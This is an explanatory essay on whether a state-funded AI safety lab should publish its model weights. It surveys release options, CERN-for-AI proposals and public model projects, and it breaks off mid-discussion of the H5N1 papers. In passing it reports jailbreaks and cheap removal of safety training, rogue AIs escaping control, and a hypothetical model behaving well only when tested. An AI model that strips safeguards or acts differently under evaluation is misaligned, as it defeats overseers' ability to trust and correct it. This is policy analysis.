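# Should a public AI safety lab release its model weights?

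## What would it mean for a public AI safety lab to release its weights?

A public AI safety lab is a state-funded body that trains its own advanced AI model mainly to study how to make such models safe. Academics and policymakers have suggested similar bodies under the name "CERN for AI". Chatham House, a London policy institute, traces the name to the physics laboratory that European governments founded in 1954 to do work no single country could afford. A public AI safety lab would eventually have to decide what to do with its model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. It could keep them on its own computers or make an open-weight release, putting them online for anyone to download. The choice matters most for a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at the time.

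### Weights, and why copying them is cheap

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple, connected units. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and, after one more simple operation, passes the result forward. A chatbot's network takes in text as numbers and outputs a guess at the next piece of text. Large models have billions of weights, which start out random. Training software, rather than an engineer, then adjusts them. It feeds the network a batch of examples, measures how wrong the output is, works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and shifts it a little in that direction. Then it repeats this with the next batch.

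This first stage, called pre-training, is the expensive one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that draws on advisers from more than thirty countries and international bodies, describes runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage, post-training, adjusts the same weights using sample answers and rewards for good output. Much of a chatbot's tendency to decline dangerous requests comes from this second stage, so that tendency too is only a pattern in the weights. A company's chatbot often also has filters, separate programs that block harmful questions and answers, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

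Training produces a file of weights. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who receives the file avoids the expense of training and needs only enough hardware to run the model, and cloud companies rent that hardware by the hour.

### The ladder of release

People tend to argue about AI models as if they were either open or closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid out six levels between the two extremes, and later that year *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) called the two-way split a false dichotomy. Versions of the ladder differ in how finely they cut it. For a public lab these rungs cover the choices:

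| Rung | What the lab gives out | What a recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | Nothing | At most, know that the model exists |
| Papers only | Written accounts of methods and results | Learn from the account and try to rebuild the work with their own chips and data |
| Hosted service | The model's answers, through an app or a programming interface | Put questions to the model and build products on it, within the lab's rules |
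| Structured access | Use or study of the model, for chosen people under agreed conditions | Run deeper tests than the public can, while the lab keeps the weights |
| Open weights | The weights | Run, inspect, retrain and pass on the model without asking anyone |
| Fully open release | The weights, training data, code and intermediate versions | All of the above, and also trace how training produced a behaviour, or repeat the training if they can pay for it |

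The order is a little misleading around the middle, because structured access gives a few people more than a hosted service gives to everyone. It can include white-box access, the ability to inspect and change a model's internals. Hosted services vary too. Bengio and colleagues assign a separate level to services that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) while the company keeps the weights.

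Most of what the press calls "open source" AI belongs on the fifth rung. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama models, which came with weights and code to run them, but without the training code and under a restrictive licence. Such a licence is only a legal condition. The weights work the same for a user who ignores it, and a lab would have to identify that user before it could sue.

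Who benefits also depends on which parts a lab publishes. A person who just wants to run the model doesn't need the training data. A researcher tracing the source of a behaviour may need it, and so may a competitor who wants to train the next model.

### What the lab loses over each downloaded copy

Suppose that a month after launch, someone discovers that the model gives workable help with attacks on power grids. If the lab hosts the model, it can tighten the filters that afternoon for every user at once. It can also search its logs for people who asked about power grids, close their accounts, slow suspicious traffic, or switch the model off while it investigates. Toh and Jain (2026) conclude in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer loses each of these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded.

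A lab that has published its weights can release a corrected version and ask people to switch. It can also ask the websites that host the files to remove them. Bengio and colleagues think removal is a real barrier for casual users, but a determined person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Even well-meaning developers who have built the model into their products keep its flaws until they choose to update.

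People who hold copies can also retrain the model, merge it with others, compress it to run on cheaper machines or connect it to tools that let it act on its own, and then upload the result for others to alter again. The lab can learn little about these altered versions from the tests it ran on the original before release. Toh and Jain point to experiments in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

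Toh and Jain oppose making frontier weights publicly downloadable, but they make hosting a model look somewhat safer than it is. They themselves cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service. A host at least has a chance to notice and stop such an attack, though how good a chance depends on how closely it monitors use.

A lab cannot take back weights it has published. That favours waiting whenever the danger is unclear, since the lab can still publish later, although waiting holds up research that outsiders could have done in the meantime. The case for waiting also assumes that the lab can protect its weights from theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could hold off the most capable attackers.

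Permanence also has benefits, which the literature on misuse tends to leave out. A researcher with a copy of the weights can rerun an experiment years later on exactly the same model, and no company or government can cut off their access.

### A lab with a model of its own

Several governments already have institutes that study the safety of advanced AI, but these differ from the public AI safety lab considered here because they work on other people's models. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science ministry that researches what advanced AI can do and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. In one case, its staff broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and, as they usually do, reported the weakness to the company, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its American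 counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had run more than 40 evaluations by the spring of 2026, some on unreleased models and some on versions with weakened safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Neither institute could publish the weights of the models it examines, because the weights belong to the companies.

That dependence has begun to cause problems. A lab with its own model would not need to ask for access, but the British institute does. It was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. By September it was reporting that no organisation outside the United States had access to the successor, Mythos 5.1, and there were press reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until an American review was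 complete. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was again testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as adding that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

It would need much more money, though. Britain has committed £360 million, about $480 million, to its institute, and the American centre was due to get about $10 million in 2026. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which could use up much of the British money and is far more than the American centre's funding. Newer public bodies still rely on companies. The AI Biosecurity Lab that Britain announced in autumn 2026 is due to use up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Eastern Eye's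 *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Some of the advocates Chatham House describes want a CERN for AI to train no models and only do safety research on models that companies agree to share.

As of December 2026, no state is publicly known to run a lab that fits the definition, with its own frontier model and safety as its main purpose. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative, a publicly owned non-profit lab that seven European countries launched on 2 December and that is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes its purpose as work on frontier models. Libnanews's *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* lists its research aims as models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science,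 and safety is not among them. The evidence for and against release therefore has to come from companies, public projects with other aims, and other sciences.

### Why the choice differs from a company's

A company that publishes its best model gives away what it sells. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* observes that the leading American developers keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model to copy the behaviour of a larger one. Other companies, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published weights. A public lab has no sales to protect, so it lacks one large reason for secrecy and must justify withholding anything on other grounds. It also has no sales revenue to fund a hosted service, so the computing cost of answering every user's question would come out of the public budget.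 With an open-weight release, whoever runs a copy of the model pays for the computing.

A public lab owes the public something in return for its funding, but that could mean access to the model or protection from its dangers. The lab's safety mission could also support either choice. Chatham House lists goods that private companies might undersupply and a public body could provide: benchmarks for testing how robust models are, auditing tools, and datasets for finding harmful biases. A lab could publish all of those and keep its weights. But if the point of training a model is to have people study it, restricting it to the lab's own staff wastes some of the money. However, a safety lab whose model was used in a serious attack would have failed at its mission.

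A government that owns a lab has to worry about lawsuits, reputation and customers, as a company does, but also about what hostile states would do with the weights. It would answer politically for harm done with a model it commissioned. It also knows more than a company does about who might attack, because it holds classified intelligence that developers lack. CERN's council gives each member state one vote and decides by simple majority. A jointly owned AI lab governed the same way could publish its weights over the objections of some of the governments that paid for them, and those governments could not undo the release.

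### The competing claims

Supporters of release argue that openness lets outsiders check the lab's work, speeds up research and keeps control of AI from concentrating in a few hands. For a public lab, they can add that state-funded researchers normally publish their results and that taxpayers have a claim on what they paid for. They can also argue that capable open-weight models are already available, so another would add little marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools.

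Opponents reply that a release gives the model to criminals and rival states as well as researchers, that safeguards are easily removed, and that nobody can undo a mistaken release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* accepted that openness had done more good than harm for most software and most AI. But it concluded that the risks of some highly capable models expected soon could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that if so, developers should not open them, "at least not initially". Many opponents think structured access could give researchers most of what they need. Others hope for a model that stays safe no matter who has it, which would resolve much of the disagreement if somebody could build it.

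The risks and benefits of releasing the weights depend a good deal on how capable the lab's model is. Chatham House expected that a CERN for AI would probably not control the most capable systems. If that is right, and the lab's model is weaker than models anyone can already download, releasing it would add little danger, and researchers would learn little from its weights alone that they could not learn elsewhere. The training data and intermediate versions might still be valuable, because developers rarely publish them. If the lab does reach the frontier, its weights would be far more useful to safety researchers and far more dangerous to release.

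## What do proposed and existing public AI projects do with their weights?

Several proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ on whether to release the weights. Some people want such a lab because everyone could download its models. Others want it because one well-guarded project could keep the strongest models from being stolen. None of these labs exists. Public bodies in the United States and Switzerland have begun to back their own AI models, mostly for science, and in each case they have planned to publish the weights.

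### Proposals that begin with openness

LAION, a German non-profit best known for its free image datasets, made the most open of the proposals in March 2023. An open letter had just called for a pause in developing more powerful AI. Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research*, replied that under a pause, companies and states would keep working in secret while public researchers lost the means to check them. They asked the European Union, the United States, Britain and other willing countries to build a shared computing facility with at least 100,000 specialised AI chips. The facility would open-source its models and give researchers the training data. They argued that someone who can only send questions to a company's model can never find out exactly what it has learned. Small companies and governments could also fine-tune the open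 models for their own purposes while keeping control of their data.

Schuhmann and colleagues' petition also called for the facility to house safety labs with graded security levels, like those of biological laboratories, where recognised experts would carry out high-risk work under democratic regulation. The results would be public. A biological laboratory can publish what it learns about a virus without releasing the virus. The petition promises open models and open results, but it doesn't make clear whether the weights of a model that the safety labs judged too risky would also be withheld, and that question is most of the problem for a public AI safety lab.

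In 2024 Juijn, Pataki and colleagues gave a more detailed answer in *CERN for AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The lab they describe comes close to a public AI safety lab, because it would train frontier models and its core mission would be the unsolved problem of making them trustworthy. They estimate that it would cost €30–35 billion over three years. At the time, the eight supercomputers that the EU runs jointly with its member states had about 32,000 AI chips in total, a third of what LAION had asked for.

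Juijn and colleagues propose splitting the lab's work between two tiers of security. They use a scale from RAND, an American research institute, that grades defences by the attacks they can probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs with about $1,000 to spend, level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal staff, and level 5 might stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with a budget of around $1 billion. Most research would be done at levels 1 and 2, where outside partners could take part. Models that crossed the lab's own danger thresholds would move to levels 3 and 4, along with some work on cyber defence. At these levels, the lab would store the weights centrally, limit which employees could access them, and periodically test the integrity of its staff. Juijn and colleagues expect that later models might need level 5.

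Their chapter on open source doesn't commit the lab to publishing or withholding its weights. It cites a 2024 review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which found too little evidence either to justify substantial restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. The chapter says that if companies keep releasing open models that match the best closed ones, the lab should mostly build on those, because training its own equivalents would duplicate the work at great expense. It would still train some models from scratch to try neglected methods. If evidence emerges that the next generation of models can, for example, help someone design a bioweapon, open releases should stop and the lab should develop closed models itself, in the secure tier. The lab might also start in the first situation and move to the second.

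This leaves little room for a public lab to publish a frontier model, because the lab trains one only when such models have become too dangerous to publish. While they are safe to publish, companies already publish them, so the lab has little reason to train its own. The chapter does not cover a case that seems quite likely, in which the best models are not very dangerous but companies keep them closed to protect their sales. A public release would add the most in that case, since nobody else would be offering a comparable model.

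A year later, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) turned the idea into a sequence adapted from *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. The lab would start by open-sourcing its models, so that small firms could build on work they couldn't afford to do themselves. When a model became too risky to open-source, the lab would license its weights to qualified companies in exchange for funding. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the lab would keep the weights and sell access through a hosted service. Political representatives of the member countries would have ultimate control, advised by two independent expert boards. The chapter on diffusion doesn't define the risk thresholds, and the proposal leaves the safety of released models to a framework that the lab would still have to write.

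The proposal doesn't dwell on the security risk of its licensing stage. Every company that receives the weights is another place to steal them from, so they would be only as secure as the least careful licensee keeps them.

The plan's funding also brings back the commercial motive for secrecy that a public lab is supposed to lack. Petropoulos and colleagues think the hosted service might earn more than the lab's programmes cost, leaving a surplus for the member countries to share. The 2024 report had already argued that if the EU borrowed to build the lab, the lab would have to be designed to pay for itself. A lab that depends partly on selling access to its best model loses income whenever it releases that model's weights, and its board would know this when deciding whether the model was too dangerous to release.

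### Proposals that begin with secrecy

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, imagines a growing coalition of companies and countries that would eventually run the most advanced AI project in the world. Before pooling anything that makes AI more capable, the members would build chips and data centres that meet RAND's security level 5. He thinks that otherwise somebody, possibly somebody reckless, would steal whatever the project achieved. He would count this stage as a success when nobody could take the weights out of the building without a highly visible series of decisions by many people. The members would then work on safety, agree on a plan for going further, and build AI far beyond human ability. They would distribute AI widely only in the last stage, mostly as smaller, distilled versions.

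He describes that last stage as a range of options. The project could apply its strongest model directly to problems such as disease and publish the solutions. It could give people everywhere limited remote access to that model and freer access to weaker ones. It could install weaker models in secure data centres around the world. It could also publish the weights of weaker models, which he calls the strongest kind of access, because nobody can undo it, and the most open to abuse. He puts "weaker" in brackets in this option because he thinks very advanced AI might by then have made society resilient enough to cope with the release of the strongest model. He also expects the project to distribute some weights along the way.

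The plan depends on a large lead. A project far ahead of its competitors can slow down when a safety problem appears, and a careless rival can't catch up by skipping the precautions. Brundage lists protected weights, along with computing power and engineers, among the things that would preserve the lead. Publishing the best model's weights would give much of it away in a day. He acknowledges that outside scientists would still need to study the model, and suggests special interfaces or site visits. He also says he isn't sure the plan is right.

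*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposes even more secrecy. Bengio called for a network of independent non-profit labs in several democracies, funded mostly by governments. Their only mission would be to defend humanity against "rogue AIs", meaning systems that pursue harmful goals, whether somebody gave them those goals or they escaped human control. He reasoned that whoever or whatever builds a rogue AI will probably start from the latest published research. If the labs published their defensive methods, an attacker could design around them, and if they published their advances in AI capability, the attacker could build a system as capable as theirs. The labs would therefore share both only with one another. If a discovery had a safe use, in medicine for example, they would give universities and companies what they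 needed to develop it.

Bengio doesn't discuss weights directly in this proposal, but a lab that hides its advances can hardly publish a model that contains them. He does address the main objection, that secrecy concentrates power, and concedes that limits on open-source distribution could leave a few labs with dangerous influence over everyone else. He proposes having several labs in different countries, so that if one democracy collapses, or one lab creates a rogue AI by mistake, the others will have systems of comparable strength. A later essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025), lists destructive chaos caused by weak actors and the concentration of power among strong ones as separate catastrophic risks. Publishing weights probably reduces the concentration and adds to the chaos. A closed group of labs accepts some concentration to avoid the chaos,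 and whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the group governs itself.

Brundage worries about concentration too, and would address it by separating control of the AI from where it is hosted. He suggests public input on the rules for the AI's behaviour, approval from a wider range of people for the riskiest decisions, and perhaps some decisions by randomly selected citizens. This would give the public a say over the model without releasing its weights. LAION's supporters might answer that this say is worth less if the public can't inspect the model.

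### The American government's open model

The public bodies that have started to back models have followed LAION's approach, but with much less money and different aims. The most ambitious is the US Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories and leads the Genesis Mission, a programme that began with an executive order in November 2025 and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for scientific research, and named the first one Genesis-Science-1. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a language model with about a trillion weights, which would take up around two terabytes.

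Arcee AI, an American company that publishes the weights of all its models, will train this model for the Department. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company will secure the computing power, curate the data, carry out both stages of training, and handle evaluation and release. The national laboratories will supply scientific material, choose realistic research tasks, design tests and check the results. Genesis-Science-1 will build on the next generation of Arcee's Trinity series. Trinity Large, the company's largest model when it announced the project, had 400 billion weights but used only some of them for each piece of text, which saves computing. Genesis-Science-1 is therefore a company's model that uses government data and carries the government's name, and Arcee was already in the business of releasing open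 weights before the Department became involved.

Arcee AI promises to release the weights, a technical report and some public demonstrations. It doesn't list the full training data or the training code, so the release would be open-weight but not fully open. The company said in July 2026 that the release would come "later this year", and it doesn't appear to have happened yet. FedScoop, which covers technology in the American government, reported in August that the model was under development. The Department's web page still describes the training in the future tense, although the page may be out of date. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) describes a smaller release, a free package of guidance and workflows for scientists who use AI coding tools, which contains no model.

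The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that the Department wants open weights partly because a laboratory may need to run a model on its own machines, keep one version unchanged for years, adapt it to a specialised field and avoid permanent dependence on an outside service. These are good reasons for a laboratory to hold a copy of the weights, but they don't justify publishing them, because Arcee could license the model to all 17 laboratories without posting it online. The case for publishing has to rest on the Department's other aims, which are to bring scientists outside government together around shared tools and to make advanced AI cheaper for them to use.

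The Department's scientists will apparently use hosted models for some jobs and models they hold themselves for others, much as companies do. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a gateway that gives participating institutions hosted access: they can choose a frontier model, generate a key and start working. The Department announced awards to 278 teams from 342 institutions, and all of them are to get access to the platform. Reflection AI, another American open-weight developer, agreed in May 2026 to supply models to the national laboratories. Some of the project's allies make a stronger claim for open weights, and Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) quotes the argument that "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model," but the Department doesn't act as if that were true.

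Material from the laboratories has to pass the Department's release review before it reaches Arcee. The Department of Energy (2026) governs a separate selection process for outside contributors, with advice from universities, laboratories and industry. The process has five gates: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. None is named for misuse, though "rights and handling" could presumably screen out some hazardous material. The application form collects only descriptions, and contributors set the terms for using their material. The first applications for pre-training data closed on 14 August 2026, a week after the Department's launch notice, and successful applicants had to deliver the data by 28 August.

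The published plans discuss at length testing whether the model does sound science, but they don't describe a test for dangerous capabilities before release. Under these plans, the model will work inside a system that restricts its tools, records what it does and requires human approval for decisions that affect safety, security or publication. But that system, like a chatbot's filters, is not part of the weights. The Department of Energy notes that open weights don't remove the need for such controls and that each institution must enforce its own. Someone planning an attack won't enforce any, though a national laboratory probably will.

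### What the Department had asked, and what it heard

The Department had raised the question of open weights two years earlier. In July 2024 it introduced an initiative called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology, intended to build the world's most powerful scientific AI models from its classified and unclassified data. That September it asked the public, among other things, how to weigh national security against the benefits to researchers of open-sourcing its scientific and energy models.

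The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies pandemics and biological weapons, replied in November. Its *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science* (Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, 2024) focused on two kinds of model that could contribute to a pandemic. The first would make it much easier to bring back a dangerous virus that is extinct or now exists only in laboratories. The second would substantially help someone create a new pathogen able to start a pandemic among people, animals or plants.

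They propose that the Department prevent anyone from using its resources to develop models likely to pose such risks. If a formal review finds that a particular model's benefits outweigh these risks, they would let the Department develop it, but not open-source it or make it public. They also want the Department to protect the weights against theft, leaks and insiders, preferably in secure government facilities, and to hold any university or company that receives the model to similar standards.

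In the broadest part of their answer, Hanke and colleagues advise the Department not to publish weights, code or other information that would let somebody modify a model until it could do these things, for example by training it further on sensitive biological data or removing its safeguards. They cite a modified version of Meta's Llama 2 that provided information on biological weapons much more readily than the original. Under this standard, a lab has to judge what others could turn its model into, so the model's good behaviour at launch counts for little. The standard is sensible but hard to apply. Anyone can retrain any open model on hazardous data, so a lab needs to estimate how much its own model would contribute to the result, and Hanke and colleagues don't say how large a contribution should rule out release.

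In their reply, Hanke and colleagues want scientists to go on sharing most biological data. They would restrict only a narrow class, such as data that links a potential pandemic pathogen's genes to how easily it spreads or how well it evades vaccines, and would let researchers with a legitimate need apply for access. Keeping such data out of training is a form of data filtering, which has worked in some cases and failed in others. Hanke and colleagues also recommend that the Department set its danger thresholds before it tests a model, run the tests before release, and decide in advance what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The options include limiting access to the weights and stopping development. They would keep the detailed results confidential, because a report on how to get dangerous answers from a model would help people who want to misuse it.

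Genesis-Science-1 looks fairly low-risk by these standards, at least at first. Its initial subjects are old scientific software, experimental analysis, simulations, materials and energy. But biology is on the Department's longer list of fields for the open models, and the Department is inviting outside teams to make specialised versions. A general model with about a trillion weights would also contain some knowledge of biology, even if nobody trained it on the subject deliberately. The Department may well be planning the tests that the Johns Hopkins group recommended. If it published the thresholds before the weights, outsiders could judge whether it had followed the advice.

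### Smaller models, published more completely

OMAI (Open Multimodal Infrastructure to Accelerate Science) is a more open American project. SiliconANGLE's *NSF and Nvidia partner develop fully open AI models* (2025) reports that the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, is contributing $75 million and the chip company Nvidia $77 million. All of the money goes to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit that will train models on scientific literature. Ai2 plans to publish the models along with their training data, code and evaluation methods, so that others can reproduce the work.

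The combined $152 million has to cover several years of work and would not pay for a leading model. Ai2 isn't trying to compete at that level. Noah Smith, one of its research directors, told SiliconANGLE that the institute doesn't believe in a general-purpose model that suits everyone. The largest version of Olmo 3, a fully open model that Ai2 released in November 2025, has 32 billion weights, about a thirtieth of the number planned for Genesis-Science-1. OMAI's early priorities are new materials, predicting what proteins do, and known weaknesses in existing language models. The last overlaps slightly with safety research. Ai2 scheduled a major release for early 2027, about 18 months after the August 2025 launch, and said it would share datasets and evaluations in the meantime.

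Switzerland has gone furthest in publishing its model. In September 2025, its two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained both on a public supercomputer, using text in more than 1,800 languages, as part of a programme partly funded by the board that oversees the universities. Along with the weights, they published the training code, intermediate versions and data preparation scripts under a permissive licence. They excluded from the training data websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. The release shows that a public body can train a usable model and be open about where its data came from.

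By a rough estimate, Apertus, the most complete public release of its kind, was trained with somewhat less computing than OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out two and a half years earlier, in March 2023. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. The larger Apertus model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. Juijn and colleagues put GPT-4 at around 10²⁵. Better methods get more out of the same computing, so Apertus was probably less than two and a half years behind the frontier in ability. Still, the project's technical report claimed results close to the best only among fully open models.

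### Why these releases are weak evidence

If Apertus has caused no serious harm, that is weak evidence of what would happen if a lab published a frontier model. The decision to release Apertus was easy because people could already download stronger models from companies, so the Swiss release gave attackers almost nothing new. OMAI's budget suggests that its models will also be weaker than those already available to download. Genesis-Science-1 may come closer to the frontier, but its size alone doesn't show that, because a model with a trillion weights can be mediocre if the data or training is poor. Nobody will know how capable it is until independent testers have the finished model.

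None of the three is a safety project either. Their funders wanted better tools for scientists, or a model that works in many languages and respects copyright. Safety researchers can use the results, including intermediate versions of Apertus, which are a kind of material companies rarely give them. But a public AI safety lab might create dangerous behaviour in order to study it, which these projects were not set up to do. It could end up holding one model trained to deceive its users and another with its safeguards removed. No public body has yet had to decide whether to publish the weights of frontier models like these.

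## Do the norms of public science call for release?

Publicly funded scientists normally publish their findings, so a public AI safety lab that withheld its model weights would seem to break with custom. How serious that objection is depends on what the custom is for and whether it covers the weights themselves or only what the lab learns by studying them.

### Where the norm comes from

The best-known account of the norms of science is *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), in which the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that scientists treat as binding on one another. He called one of them "communism", meaning common ownership. Discoveries build on the work of past and present colleagues, so they belong to the whole community, and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Boyle's law is named after Boyle, but neither he nor his heirs could stop anyone from using it.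 Secrecy breaks the norm even when the motive is innocent. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish. Later writers admired his talent but criticized him for leaving important discoveries unpublished.

In Merton's account, the norm also makes science work better. Scientists earn recognition only by publishing, so wanting credit leads them to share. Sharing lets each generation start where the last one stopped. It also lets expert colleagues check every claim by repeating the work and looking for mistakes. Merton thought scientists rarely committed fraud because of this checking, not because they were unusually honest. He was describing what scientists approve and disapprove of, and he made no exception in his essay for dangerous discoveries. In a footnote added after the war, he wrote that Hiroshima had made many more scientists think about the social consequences of their work.

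CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, and bars it from work on military requirements. The ban on military work makes the duty to publish easier to follow, because a physics laboratory that does no weapons research has few results worth hiding. An AI safety lab would have more, such as new ways to break a model's safeguards. The convention also allows member states to withhold information from CERN for their own security, so the duty to publish falls on the laboratory and not on the governments that own it.

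Anyone who copies this clause into the founding treaty of a "CERN for AI" should first decide whether "results" includes weights. CERN's convention can be amended only if every member state accepts the change. Under the same terms, one government could hold an AI lab to a publishing rule that all the other members had come to regret.

The American version of the norm grew out of a security scare in the early 1980s, when officials in Washington worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were collecting military technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences study found in 1982 that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that open research had contributed little to this. President Reagan then signed the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, which makes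 it government policy to leave the products of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the research. It must consider whether to do so before it awards a grant, and review the question periodically afterwards. It can't put other restrictions on unclassified work unless a statute provides for them. These rules protect researchers from vague pressure to keep their work secret.

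NSDD-189 is weaker support for open weights than it seems. It limits what the government can forbid but doesn't oblige a lab to publish. Its definition of fundamental research also excludes industrial development, design and production. Experiments on a finished model would clearly count as research, but the months-long training run that produces a working chatbot looks a lot like production. Frazier (2024) warns in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* that the line between pure and applied research is hard to find, and places research on AI risks towards the pure end.

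Classification would be an awkward way to control weights. An agency would have to make its first decision before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Classifying the weights would also shut out most academics and nearly all foreign researchers, the people best placed to check the lab's work independently.

### A result or an instrument?

Merton, the convention and NSDD-189 all favour publishing results. It is less clear whether weights count as results, because they are both the product of one expensive experiment and equipment for many later ones.

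People who see weights as a result can point out that a training run produces weights much as an accelerator run produces data. CERN's practice supports their view. In its open science policy, CERN (2022) commits itself to releasing experimental data, treats research software as an integral part of its research products, and shares hardware designs under open licences. CERN doesn't give away its accelerators, but copying an accelerator for everyone who wanted one would be impractical. Weights are easy to copy, so a lab can't give that reason for withholding them.

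The best argument that the norms of public science call for release is about replication. Physicists study particles that exist everywhere, so a second laboratory with enough money can check a finding on a different machine, but a finding about an AI model may be true of only one set of weights. Suppose the lab reports that its model behaves well when it can tell it is being tested and badly when it can't. Outsiders who have only the paper can't try new questions or look inside the network for the cause. Training a second model by the same method would be very expensive, and because training starts from random values, the second model would normally end up with different weights and might not show the behaviour. Without access to the original model, other scientists would have to take the lab's word for the finding, which publication is meant to make unnecessary.

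One argument for calling weights an instrument is that the CERN convention lists accelerators among a laboratory's apparatus, separately from the results that CERN must publish. Merton's definition of knowledge also supports this view, because he meant confirmed, logically consistent statements of regularities, and a file of 100 billion numbers contains no such statements. The lab could publish all its findings, such as what the model can do or which training method made it more honest, without releasing the weights.

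Many of these findings would also be general enough for others to test without the lab's model. If the lab claims that a training method reduces deception, outsiders can try the method on open models they already have. A method that works only on the lab's own model would have little value. Chatham House similarly distinguishes research into a model's internal workings, which may not require the latest models, from designing tests for a particular model, which may require a copy of it.

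CERN generally doesn't release its raw data. Techdirt's *Seven Years Ago, CERN Gave Open Access A Huge Boost* quotes the reasons, which include the complexity of the data, the knowledge of the detector that users would need and the computing required. These are reasons of convenience, so they show that an open laboratory can release selectively, but not that it should keep secrets.

Treating the weights as an instrument that the lab can withhold is less cautious than it sounds. CERN shares its hardware designs, and the nearest equivalent for an AI lab would be to publish its training code and a full description of its method. A rival state with enough chips and data might then train a similar model. This approach would therefore keep the model from criminals and small groups much better than from governments.

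A third comparison, between model weights and a biological specimen, probably fits best. When a virologist reports that a new strain has an unusual property, colleagues need the strain to check the claim. Researchers likewise need a model's weights to check claims about that particular model. Virologists do share dangerous strains, but with laboratories equipped to hold them.

If weights are treated as a specimen, the different purposes of openness require different levels of access. Scientists can earn credit by publishing a paper. To correct errors and replicate findings, some independent people need full access to the model, but not everyone does. Cumulative work gains the most from a public release, because nobody can predict who will have the next useful idea. So the norm strongly supports letting outside experts work on the weights, and less strongly supports letting everyone download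 them.

A lab that restricts access to chosen experts could choose lenient ones. Another of Merton's norms, universalism, is that scientists should judge a claim without regard to the nationality or status of the person who makes it. He extended this to careers in science, which he thought should be closed only to people who lack competence. A lab that chose researchers by nationality or employer would break that norm, though possibly for good security reasons.

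### The bird flu papers

Biologists have already had a long public argument about whether to withhold research. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever passed from person to person. Until these experiments, scientists hadn't known whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

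The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research, and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review both papers. In December 2011, according to NIH (2011), the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. It had never given such advice before, and in 2005 it had supported open publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 pandemic flu virus. The new advice wasn't binding, and because the research was unclassified, the government could do little more than ask under NSDD-189.

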